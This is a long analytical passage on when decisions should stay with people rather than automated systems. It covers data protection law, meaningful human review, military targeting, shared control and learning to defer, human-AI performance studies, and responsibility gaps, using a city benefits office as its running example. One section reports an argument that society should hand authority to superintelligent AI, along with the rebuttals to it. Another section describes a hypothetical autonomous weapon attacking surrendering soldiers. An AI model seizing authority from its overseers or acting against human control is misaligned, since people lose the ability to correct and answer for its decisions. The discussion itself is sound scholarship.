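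The Council, which represents the member states, announced its position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council must now negotiate. Members of the European Parliament have proposed their own amendments, and the privacy group noyb analysed over 1,000 of them for its *Ranking*. Until the institutions agree, Article 22 stays as it is.

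Britain has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. An organisation may now make most significant decisions automatically if it has safeguards. Under the chapter *Rights of the data subject*, which contains the new articles, it must tell people about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

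Stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records. To automate decisions using such data, an organisation needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. If the city were in the UK, it could probably automate the mother's case, which depended on a job record. It would have to meet the stricter conditions to automate a disability payment based on medical records.

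The UK regulator describes the change as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*). If the decision were truly reserved for people, an official would have to look at the family's case before the money stopped. With only a right of challenge, the mother has to notice the mistake, understand it and complain, and she may already be behind on the rent by the time anybody reads her letter.

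### Meaningful human involvement

Whichever system of rules applies, a lot depends on whether a person really took part in the decision. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, explains that human review determines whether a decision counts as solely automated, and that organisations must also carry it out to comply with data protection law.

Early guidelines from European regulators, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), state that a controller, the organisation in charge of the data, cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". UK law now explicitly treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Parliament left the meaning of that phrase open. Under Article 22D, a minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that say which kinds of involvement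 count, so a future government could lower the standard without changing the Act.

For now, the most detailed account is in draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- consider the data and other factors behind the decision;
- understand how the system works, including its limits and risks;
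- have the authority and discretion to change the result;
- act before the organisation applies the decision to the person.

The reviewer has to do this in every case, because a spot check leaves nobody involved in the unchecked cases. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. Engineers who designed the software don't count as reviewers, since they finished their work long before anyone knew about this family.

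The ICO also looked at how employers used automated hiring tools. Most employers thought the tools only supported their managers' decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a manager who has been trained to review every applicant, but who reads the applications the tool marks green and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, so two applicants for the same job can have different legal protection even though the same manager handled both applications.

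The benefits office could easily end up like this, because 10,000 recommendations over 20 working days is 500 a day. If officials study the doubtful cases but accept the ones the system marks as near certain with little scrutiny, the latter would legally count as automated decisions, and those families would be entitled to the safeguards. This seems right, because the classification depends on how much attention each family got rather than on the official's job description.

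The guidance's definition of a decision has a weakness. The ICO says that software makes no decision of its own when it only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as rejecting a type of payment card that a shop doesn't accept. An office could argue that "stop the payment if the travel records show no return" is such a rule. HMRC's matching was not much more sophisticated than that, and it went wrong in thousands of cases. On that reading, the definition would protect people only from more sophisticated software.

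In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee said the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission to disagree and enough time to act on it. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), starts with the reviewer's authority. In one of its examples, a prisoner's application for parole, the reviewer must have the power to alter the outcome.

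Making officials independent is harder than giving them authority. An official who sees "stop payment: 94% confidence" before opening the file already knows what the system recommends, and people tend to follow a machine's advice even when the evidence contradicts it. On a strict reading of the committee's words, officials might have to judge the case before seeing the recommendation. That would protect their independence but use up most of the time the city hoped to save.

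The Joint Committee on Human Rights' wider concern in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is that people often do not know that AI has affected them. The committee asked for prior approval of systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and for bans on some uses, such as inferring people's emotions, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*. The deadline for the government's answer has since passed "with no commitments", in the words of Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry.

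Even careful human involvement may not help the family. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, distinguishes "meaningful" oversight, in which a person takes an active and substantive part, from "effective" oversight, which improves outcomes. An official could read the mother's whole file, agree with the outdated record and still satisfy most of the ICO's criteria. The law gives her much less protection against a badly considered decision than against one that nobody considered.

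### Decisions to use force

Choosing a military target meets nearly all of the five tests, so one might expect it to be the decision most strictly reserved for people. The most common moral argument for reserving it is about dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that machines lack "morality and mortality" and should not have power over people's lives. A machine that kills cannot recognise its victim as a person, and on this view even a lawful target is owed a decision by someone who can.

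Critics reply that war rarely gives people this kind of attention. A gunner who shells a map reference has not considered the individuals there either, and a bereaved family may not care what fired the shell. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might follow the laws of war better than soldiers, because they don't panic or take revenge. Amanda Sharkey, who is critical of autonomous weapons, warned in 2019 against relying on dignity alone, since people disagree about what it means and there are other good objections to these weapons.

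The critics are right that dignity does not separate autonomous weapons from much ordinary killing at a distance, but the gunner's ability to refuse does. A soldier who learns that the map reference is a school can decline to fire, and can later face trial for firing anyway. This is a version of the arguments from answerability and legitimacy, and it would still apply to a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

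The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, was revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them, though some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. As with the cardiologists' settings, people set the policy but don't decide every action. Here, however, the department decides what level of human judgment is appropriate, and the people the weapons may be used against have not agreed to the policy.

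A disaster can also happen when a person makes the final decision. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

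Each of these accounts would blame different people. If the intelligence was simply out of date, the case resembles the mother's job record, and the first people to question are those who should have updated it. If officers ignored warnings, they had what they needed to stop the strike. If they relied too heavily on the system, whoever set the pace is partly at fault. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. But many teams may have worked at once, so this does not show how long anyone spent on the school. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so outsiders could not tell how much the AI contributed.

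The same month, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In the Chinese account, described in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Even if both governments mean it, taking part is a weak requirement, because by Amodei's account of how the system works, a person also took part in the strike on Minab.

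### The dispute over superintelligent AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies also argued about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, "safely hand over authority to superintelligent ...". As Mills describes the reasoning, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters point to self-driving cars, saying people should drive far less once evidence shows the cars are safer.

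Two executives at other companies objected, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei, who said in February that where lives or safety were at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That month he also argued that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deployed them first. But he had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

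Amodei replied within hours that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post quoted by Castro (2026) in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he wrote that people should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He thought the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he did not address his previous remarks on the subject.

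He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to a second report by Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him. The criticism seems partly fair, because Wang and Altman stated a principle but, in the words quoted above, gave no test for which decisions people should keep. Their companies also build systems that do more and more work without approval.

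Amodei's distinction supplies a test and resembles the distinction between goals and means. It explains why he can accept an AI system that drives a car but reject one that governs. It is less helpful for the benefits office, because stopping a payment is both a task that software can complete and a use of government power. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", though this could derive from human values. Those systems would act as a benefits office for a whole society and would choose at least some of the goals. Under Weizenbaum's distinction, people would have to decide what to reward, even if software then worked out every payment.

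Giving people the formal right to make that choice may not be enough. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore". A city council could keep setting the rules for benefits while relying on software to draft the options, estimate their costs and report the results. The councillors would then have no independent way of knowing how the rules affected families.

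## Deciding when to hand over control because AI does the task better

Stopping a benefit is a borderline case for a reserved decision, and much of the office's other work isn't a candidate at all. Where there is no good reason to reserve a decision, UNESCO lets people rely on AI or cede control to it "for reasons of efficacy". To justify a handover on those grounds, a city would need to measure how well the work is done. It would first define the task and decide how serious each kind of error is. It would then test its officials and the software, separately and together, before choosing an arrangement with limits and conditions for taking back control.

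### Measuring people, software and both together

The task is to decide, for each of the 10,000 stops the software recommends in a month, whether the family has really lost its entitlement. Suppose investigators establish the true answer in every case. Officials who judge the files without seeing a recommendation get 9,000 right. The software alone gets 9,400 right and would wrongly cut off the other 600 families. When officials review the recommendations, they save 240 of those families but also reject 440 correct recommendations. That leaves 9,400 + 240 − 440, or 9,200 right.

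The software does best on its own, officials using the software come second, and officials working without it come last. When reviewers overruled the software, they were wrong about two times in three. A manager could still defend the review step by truthfully reporting that it caught 240 mistakes, so the city needs figures for all three arrangements.

The city could not afford to investigate all 10,000 cases in full, so it would use a random sample. A sample of 500 would be too small, because the margin of error on the two-point gap between 92% and 94% would be about as wide as the gap itself. With 2,000 cases, the city could be fairly confident which arrangement was better. It would also need a separate sample of families the software had not flagged, because the 10,000 cases include none of the overpayments the software missed.

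### Putting a cost on each mistake

A wrongful stop usually does more harm than a wrongly continued payment, but counting correct decisions treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 mistakes that officials make alone are wrongful stops and 700 are wrongly continued payments. The last column of the table counts each wrongful stop as three times as bad as a wrongly continued payment.

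| Arrangement | Wrongful stops | Payments wrongly continued | Total mistakes | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Software alone | 600 | 0 | 600 | 1,800 |
| Officials reviewing the software | 360 | 440 | 800 | 1,520 |

The software makes the fewest mistakes but ranks last under the city's weighting, because all its mistakes are wrongful stops, which the city counts as worse. Review prevents 240 wrongful stops but adds 440 wrongly continued payments, so it is worthwhile if a wrongful stop is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a wrongly continued payment. If it is more than about 4.3 times as bad, officials do best without the software.

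The weight reflects a choice of goals, so councillors should set it, and do so before they see the results. Otherwise, someone who prefers one arrangement can pick the weight that makes it win.

### Levels of automation

The city has more than three arrangements to choose from. The best-known list comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on undersea vehicles and mechanical arms that people operate remotely. In the wording that later became standard, its ten levels are:

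1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts and tells the person only if it decides to.
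10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The benefits office works at level 5. It would begin to cede control at level 6, where a stop might go ahead after five days unless an official objects. An official who was off sick that week would let the stop through by doing nothing. Levels 9 and 10 would undermine accountability, because the city might never learn of a stop it had a duty to explain.

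Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Their main weakness is that they rate a whole system on a single scale, while a system may automate one part of a job completely and another hardly at all. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions, each of which can have its own level. These are gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The benefits software, for example, gathers and analyses records without help, an official decides, and the software then stops the payment and prints the letter.

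The city could automate some of the four functions and not others. For example, an official could ring the family to gather information and leave the rest to the software, which might have saved the mother's payment at little cost. Parasuraman and his co-authors also want designers to look first at how automation affects the people who remain, including their workload, their grasp of the situation and their skills. An official who no longer gathers the records may be worse at judging them.

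### Sharing control continuously

Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished sharing control, where a person and a computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading it, where they take turns. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) classifies automatic emergency braking as traded control because the car briefly brakes in place of the driver. By this strict definition, software that only advises an official doesn't share control either.

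Engineers often share control of a vehicle or robot by blending two commands:

u = a·u_human + (1 − a)·u_machine

Here u is the command that reaches the motors, and a is the person's share of control, from 0 (the machine has full control) to 1 (the person does). If the driver steers 10 degrees left, the machine steers 2 degrees left, and a is 0.75, the wheels turn 8 degrees left.

Designers disagree about how to divide control between the person and the machine. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) keeps the split constant. *BlenDAgger* (2026) gives the person a larger share when their commands diverge, when the machine's uncertainty is high or when the person pushes hard on the controls. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) raises the robot's share as it becomes more confident about what the user wants, but caps it at 80%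 because earlier research found that users like to keep some control. In a user study, Dragan and Srinivasa's *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013) found that the right balance depends on the context and even on the user.

Blending a person's control with a computer's can also fail badly, because the average of two safe paths may be unsafe (Trautman, 2015, *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*). If a wheelchair user steers left around a pillar and the chair's computer steers right, averaging the two can send the chair into the pillar. Blending also makes responsibility harder to trace, because neither the user nor the computer chose the path the chair took.

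In most office decisions, a compromise between the software's answer and a person's doesn't work. Paying half a benefit, for example, would be wrong whether or not the family is entitled to it. So someone has to settle which cases the software decides and which go to a person.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Computer scientists call this problem learning to defer. The basic rule goes back to work by C. K. Chow, published in 1970, on when a classifier should decline to answer. In the version that Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, set out, a case x should go to a person when

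expected loss of the machine on x ≥ expected loss of the person on x + c

where c is the cost of consulting the person. To apply it, the city can use its own weights, with a wrongly continued payment costing 1 and a wrongful stop costing 3. Suppose officials have an expected loss of 0.3 on cases of a certain kind, and a review costs 0.15 in staff time. The software should then act alone only when its own expected loss is below 0.45. If it has a 6% chance of being wrong about a stop, its expected loss is 3 × 0.06, or 0.18, and it goes ahead. At 20% the figure is 0.6, and the case goes to an official.

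*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a system that learns to answer and to defer from the same examples, so that it can take the expert's strengths into account. People may be better at a case because they know more about it. In an example from *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022), a doctor has the patient's medical records while the AI has only an X-ray. An official with the mother's dismissal letter on file has the same kind of advantage.

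c also changes with the workload. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) notes that the penalty for deferring a case isn't fixed when expert capacity is limited. If 300 cases are already waiting, one more delays all those behind it, so the software should decide some cases itself that it would defer to an expert in a quiet week.

Deferral makes it easier to assign responsibility because each case has one decider. But the rule works only if the software correctly estimates how likely it is to be wrong. The software treated the mother's old job as current, and nothing in the record suggested otherwise, so it would probably have reported high confidence and kept the case. The rule will not send an official the cases where the software reports high confidence but is wrong. A city that uses deferral therefore also needs people to check a random sample of the cases the software keeps.

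### How people and AI perform together

Real experiments show a pattern similar to the invented result, in which review made people better and the software worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations, with 0.2 considered small and 0.5 medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.23.

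The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed either alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 compared with using the AI alone. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People spotting fake reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. If they are right, human review works worst on the tasks where the case for handing over control is strongest.

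Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the average loss disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore looked at experiments with generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses found the same pattern in almost entirely different sets of studies.

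*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports one exception. People answered 55.5% of questions correctly alone, and people working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that GPT-4o could not solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o. If the pattern in the 2024 analysis holds, adding a person is less likely to improve on what those models achieve alone.

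The way an organisation trains its reviewers may matter as much as the model. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only ten included a condition that gave participants the right answer after each case, and the typical participant did about 30 tasks in one session. When the AI explained its advice but participants never learned the answers, the human and AI together scored 0.31 below the better of the two alone. With both explanations and answers, they scored 0.3 above it, although the uncertainty range includes zero and no study tested feedback directly. Benefits officials may never hear whether a family they cut off was entitled to its money. Sending them the results of appeals would be cheap and might help them and the AI together perform better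 than either alone.

Dividing the work between people and AI is also promising. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the researchers warn that this doesn't show the division caused the improvement. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested one such division with 167 security analysts, who sorted suspicious emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Microsoft's AI agent closes the emails it judges harmless and leaves the rest to the analysts. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. About 83% of the gain came from removing the emails the agent judged harmless.

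Bono, who works for Microsoft, also had the analysts check emails that the agent would have closed. Among these he had planted malicious emails with a false "harmless" verdict. Analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of the planted emails, while analysts working without AI missed 17%. He concludes that having people check the emails the agent would close has little benefit. But the analysts who saw the verdict still caught 54% of the planted errors, and nobody would have caught any if the agent had closed the emails. As in the benefits office, whether the check is worth the time depends on how often the agent makes such errors and how much harm each one does.

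### Cardiologists who had the right answer on the screen

In severe aortic stenosis, a heart valve has narrowed so much that many patients die without treatment. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) asked five cardiologists to read 200 heart ultrasound scans, half from patients with the severe condition. Each cardiologist read every scan once with an AI system's output and once without, with a four-week break between rounds. Independent experts had already settled the diagnoses.

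The AI flagged all 100 severe cases. The cardiologists found 79.4% of them without the AI and 83.8% with it, a rise small enough to be due to chance. With the AI, they took about four and a half minutes per scan instead of six. None of them consistently accepted its advice. The severe cases they missed with its help were mostly of a type in which one of the main measurements looks less alarming.

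This result supports letting the AI make the diagnosis, but less strongly than it first appears to. The AI also flagged 18 of the 100 patients who did not have the severe condition. All 18 had a moderate form with signs of heart damage, and Playford and colleagues think such patients may also benefit from a prompt review. The perfect score probably overstates the AI's accuracy, because the system automatically applies guideline thresholds close to those that defined the severe cases in the study. In an earlier American test, it found only 82.2% of severe cases. The cardiologists all came from one hospital department and worked only from the scans.

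The AI's maker sponsored the study, employs one of its authors and pays fees to two others. These ties are less worrying than usual because the main result was unfavorable to the product.

A hospital could use the four functions to find a middle ground between ignoring the AI and obeying it. The AI could book a further examination for every patient it flagged, while a cardiologist still wrote the diagnosis. A false alarm would then lead to an extra appointment, and if a cardiologist disagreed with the AI and missed a severe case, the patient would still be examined again.

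### The objection that human decisions cost lives

Suppose the city has measured everything, the council has set its weights, and the software alone still does best. Requiring a person to decide would then hurt people. If the city counted all mistakes equally, human review would add 200 mistakes a month. In medicine, the extra mistakes could kill patients. A hospital that always gave the cardiologist the last word might have to tell a widow that a machine had found her husband's illness and a doctor had overruled it. She might reasonably say that his life mattered more to her than having somebody to blame.

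A machine's advantage may not last, as defenders of human decisions often point out. If another agency changes how it records jobs, or a recession brings in families unlike those in the old files, last year's 94% may no longer hold. But people's performance drifts too. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.74% of the women without cancer early in the morning, but only 71.70% by late morning. Drift doesn't favour either people or machines, but it is a good reason to keep measuring both.

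A better reply is that a program's errors can fall repeatedly on the same group. Officials working separately will make many different mistakes, while a program that misreads one field will misread it for every family in the same position. HMRC's travel data would have kept failing for families who came home over the Irish land border. The software's 600 wrongful stops could all fall on seasonal workers, even though its overall accuracy looked excellent. Such an error is easy to fix once somebody notices it, perhaps easier than retraining a whole office. The city should therefore measure accuracy separately for groups such as seasonal workers, and it may reasonably accept slightly lower average accuracy to avoid ruining one group.

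Accuracy is not all that matters. The mother may value a conversation with someone who can understand why she missed a letter, and the city may want to keep staff who know how to do the work. These considerations are real, but people can also use them to protect a job or a habit. Anyone who appeals to such a value should name it and say how many extra mistakes they would accept for it. If the answer is 2,400 a year, councillors should be willing to defend that number to the families concerned.

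The most convincing reply accepts much of the objection. The widow objects to a rule that a doctor must decide each case, and human responsibility doesn't require that rule. People can answer for a policy instead, just as cardiologists answer for the threshold they set on a defibrillator without approving each shock. The city would let the software stop payments, and named officials would answer for choosing it, for its error rate and for leaving it switched on. Where the software's advantage is well established and there is no other reason to reserve the decision for a person, the objection succeeds against requiring a person to approve each case, but it doesn't excuse the city when a payment is wrongly stopped.

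### Limits, and taking control back

People can answer for a policy only if they can see its results and change it. The city should write down in advance what the software may do and what would end the arrangement. The city might let the software stop a payment only when the job record is less than three months old and the chance of error is below the deferral threshold. A daily cap on stopped payments would also help. If a fault made the software stop too many payments, it would reach the cap before it could cut off thousands of families overnight, and someone would have to find out why.

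The trigger for taking back control should come from the comparison that justified handing it over. If the city weighted all errors equally, it chose the software because it made 9,400 correct decisions alone, compared with 9,200 when officials and software worked together. If a random sample shows the software falling towards that lower figure, the reason for leaving officials out no longer holds. A monthly sample of 500 cases could miss a small decline, but it would reveal a fall to 85% almost at once. The city should also set triggers for a jump in successful appeals, a high error rate in any one group and a change in the source data. Someone must have the authority to act on these triggers without calling a meeting first.

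The city also needs people who can take over from the AI. De Winter and colleagues list loss of skill among six common pitfalls of automation, though they say experimental evidence for it is scarce. They describe a 1950s experiment in which people learned to keep a model plane level and then went one to two years without practice. In their first 15 minutes back, the participants did worse than at the end of their training. Benefits officials who took over again would also have to handle 500 cases a day under rules that had changed in the meantime.

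If the city has dismissed most of its officials, it will struggle to use its right to take back control. It could keep a small team deciding a random share of cases without the software. If the software is better, decisions in those cases would be somewhat less accurate, but the officials would stay in practice and the city would know how well people currently do alone.

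## Testing whether the person in charge has enough control to be held responsible

When a city uses software to help decide whose payments to stop and a family wrongly loses its money, it may not be fair to blame the person the city holds responsible. The city can easily name someone. If the software stops payments on its own, that can be an official assigned to answer for it, and if a person must approve each decision, it can be whoever clicked "approve".

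### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The control condition is that the person did the thing or caused the result, and could have done otherwise. The knowledge condition is that they knew what they were doing, or should have known. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, add that the person must be able to respond to moral reasons, as an ordinary benefits official can.

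Someone who fails a condition normally has an excuse. Ignorance excuses an official who approves a stop because a dismissal letter never reached the file, but not if the letter was there and the official had time to read it but never opened the file. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish an excuse from a justification, where a person breaks one duty to meet a weightier one, such as by letting down a friend who is moving house to care for their own mother in an emergency.

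### Why learning systems might leave nobody to blame

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that neither condition is met for machines that learn. People have traditionally held the manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because one of them determines what it does. A learning machine keeps changing its behaviour in response to what it encounters, so neither of them can predict what it will do, even in principle. Because they can't predict its behaviour, they have no real control over it, and blaming them would be unfair. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

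In a later chapter, *From coder to creator* (2009), Matthias argued that people cannot supervise such machines effectively, because the machines have better senses, faster processing and perfect memory. He was answering the objection that somebody could watch the machine and step in.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and looked for someone to hold responsible:

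- **The programmer:** If the makers warned that the weapon might attack the wrong people, whoever chose to use it accepted that risk. And the more the weapon learns from experience, the less its choices are the programmer's.
- **The commander:** She sent the weapon into battle, but if it really chooses its own targets, her orders did not determine this one.
- **The machine:** Punishing it makes no sense because it cannot suffer.

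Sparrow thought that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

Both arguments depend on what people need to predict. The city can't predict which family the software will wrongly cut off next, but it can learn from a sample that the software alone would wrongly cut off about 600 of the 10,000 each month. Officials can therefore be excused for not foreseeing the mother's case, but not for running a system with a known error rate. Sparrow's commander is in much the same position. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) points out that a commander with enough knowledge and training can be to blame for knowingly deploying an unpredictable weapon.

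### Four gaps in the benefits office

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think that Matthias described only the culpability gap, which is one of four responsibility gaps. A culpability gap occurs when a harm was wrong and avoidable but everyone involved has a good excuse. In the mother's case, the engineer didn't know that another agency had failed to update its records, the manager relied on test results, and the official saw nothing unusual. If excuses like these become routine, people have less reason to take care and victims are less likely to get compensation. The philosopher John Danaher warns that people who want somebody punished may then look for a scapegoat.

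Suppose the mother only wants to know why her payment stopped, not who is to blame. If the official relied on a score she can't explain, there is a gap in moral accountability, which is people's ordinary ability to explain their actions to each other. Complex software can cause this gap, and so can a supplier that keeps its methods secret to protect its business.

A gap in public accountability opens when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. The programmers and data analysts who have taken over much of the caseworkers' discretion often work for private companies and rarely face public questions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the welfare systems of some US states. The gap widens when agencies share data, because the mother may have to find out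 which agency holds the record of her old job before anyone will correct it.

The gap in active responsibility exists before any harm occurs. Some people don't realise they have a duty to prevent harm, such as a manager who believes that side effects are not her responsibility. Others know their duty but lack the training or courage to carry it out under pressure from their superiors. HMRC had this gap when it moved its payroll check. HMRC's data matching was simple, which supports Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's view that responsibility gaps don't require machines that learn.

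Closing one gap can leave the others open. A compensation fund would pay the mother without telling her what went wrong. Software that explained its scores would help the official answer her questions, but perhaps only after her payments had stopped. The software would also do nothing about a manager who thought wrongly stopped payments were somebody else's problem.

### Are the gaps real, and do they matter?

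Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that AI may create gaps in blame but think society already tolerates such gaps. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and people accept this if engineers have kept the risk as low as feasible, both overall and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this argument assumes an agreed standard of care, which exists for bridges but is still disputed for AI. Leaving that standard to technical experts would also let them decide when they themselves are to blame.

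Peter Königs (2022) asks defenders of the gap to explain more clearly when it arises and why anyone should worry about it. The second question is a good one, because victims can still be compensated and the software fixed when nobody can be blamed. But the answer differs for each of the four gaps. The family would still need an explanation, even if it could manage without somebody to blame. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that people's ways of holding each other responsible are varied enough to cope with AI. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026), he favours a forward-looking, corrective kind of responsibility. That suits a city that has to repair its software, though the mother may also want someone to answer for what has already happened.

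Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that there are any responsibility gaps. Sometimes the harm was an accident, so blame isn't fitting. In other cases, people have overlooked someone who is indirectly to blame, such as a manager who made today's wrongful stop possible by removing a check last year.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose looking for "control gaps" instead. A control gap is a difference between the control an artificial agent has over what it does and the moral control it ought to have. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. People have a duty to close control gaps because the gaps expose others to unacceptable risks. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest four ways to close them: giving the agent moral agency, providing meaningful human control, engineering for safety, and using social control. The daily cap on stopped payments would be safety engineering.

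Shifting the focus to control is useful because an inspector can look for a control gap before anyone gets hurt. It helps less with gaps in explanation, which can remain after a genuine accident. Indirect blame can also be very slight. If a dozen people each made a small misjudgement, each deserves only a little blame, and the total may seem too small to a family that has lost its home.

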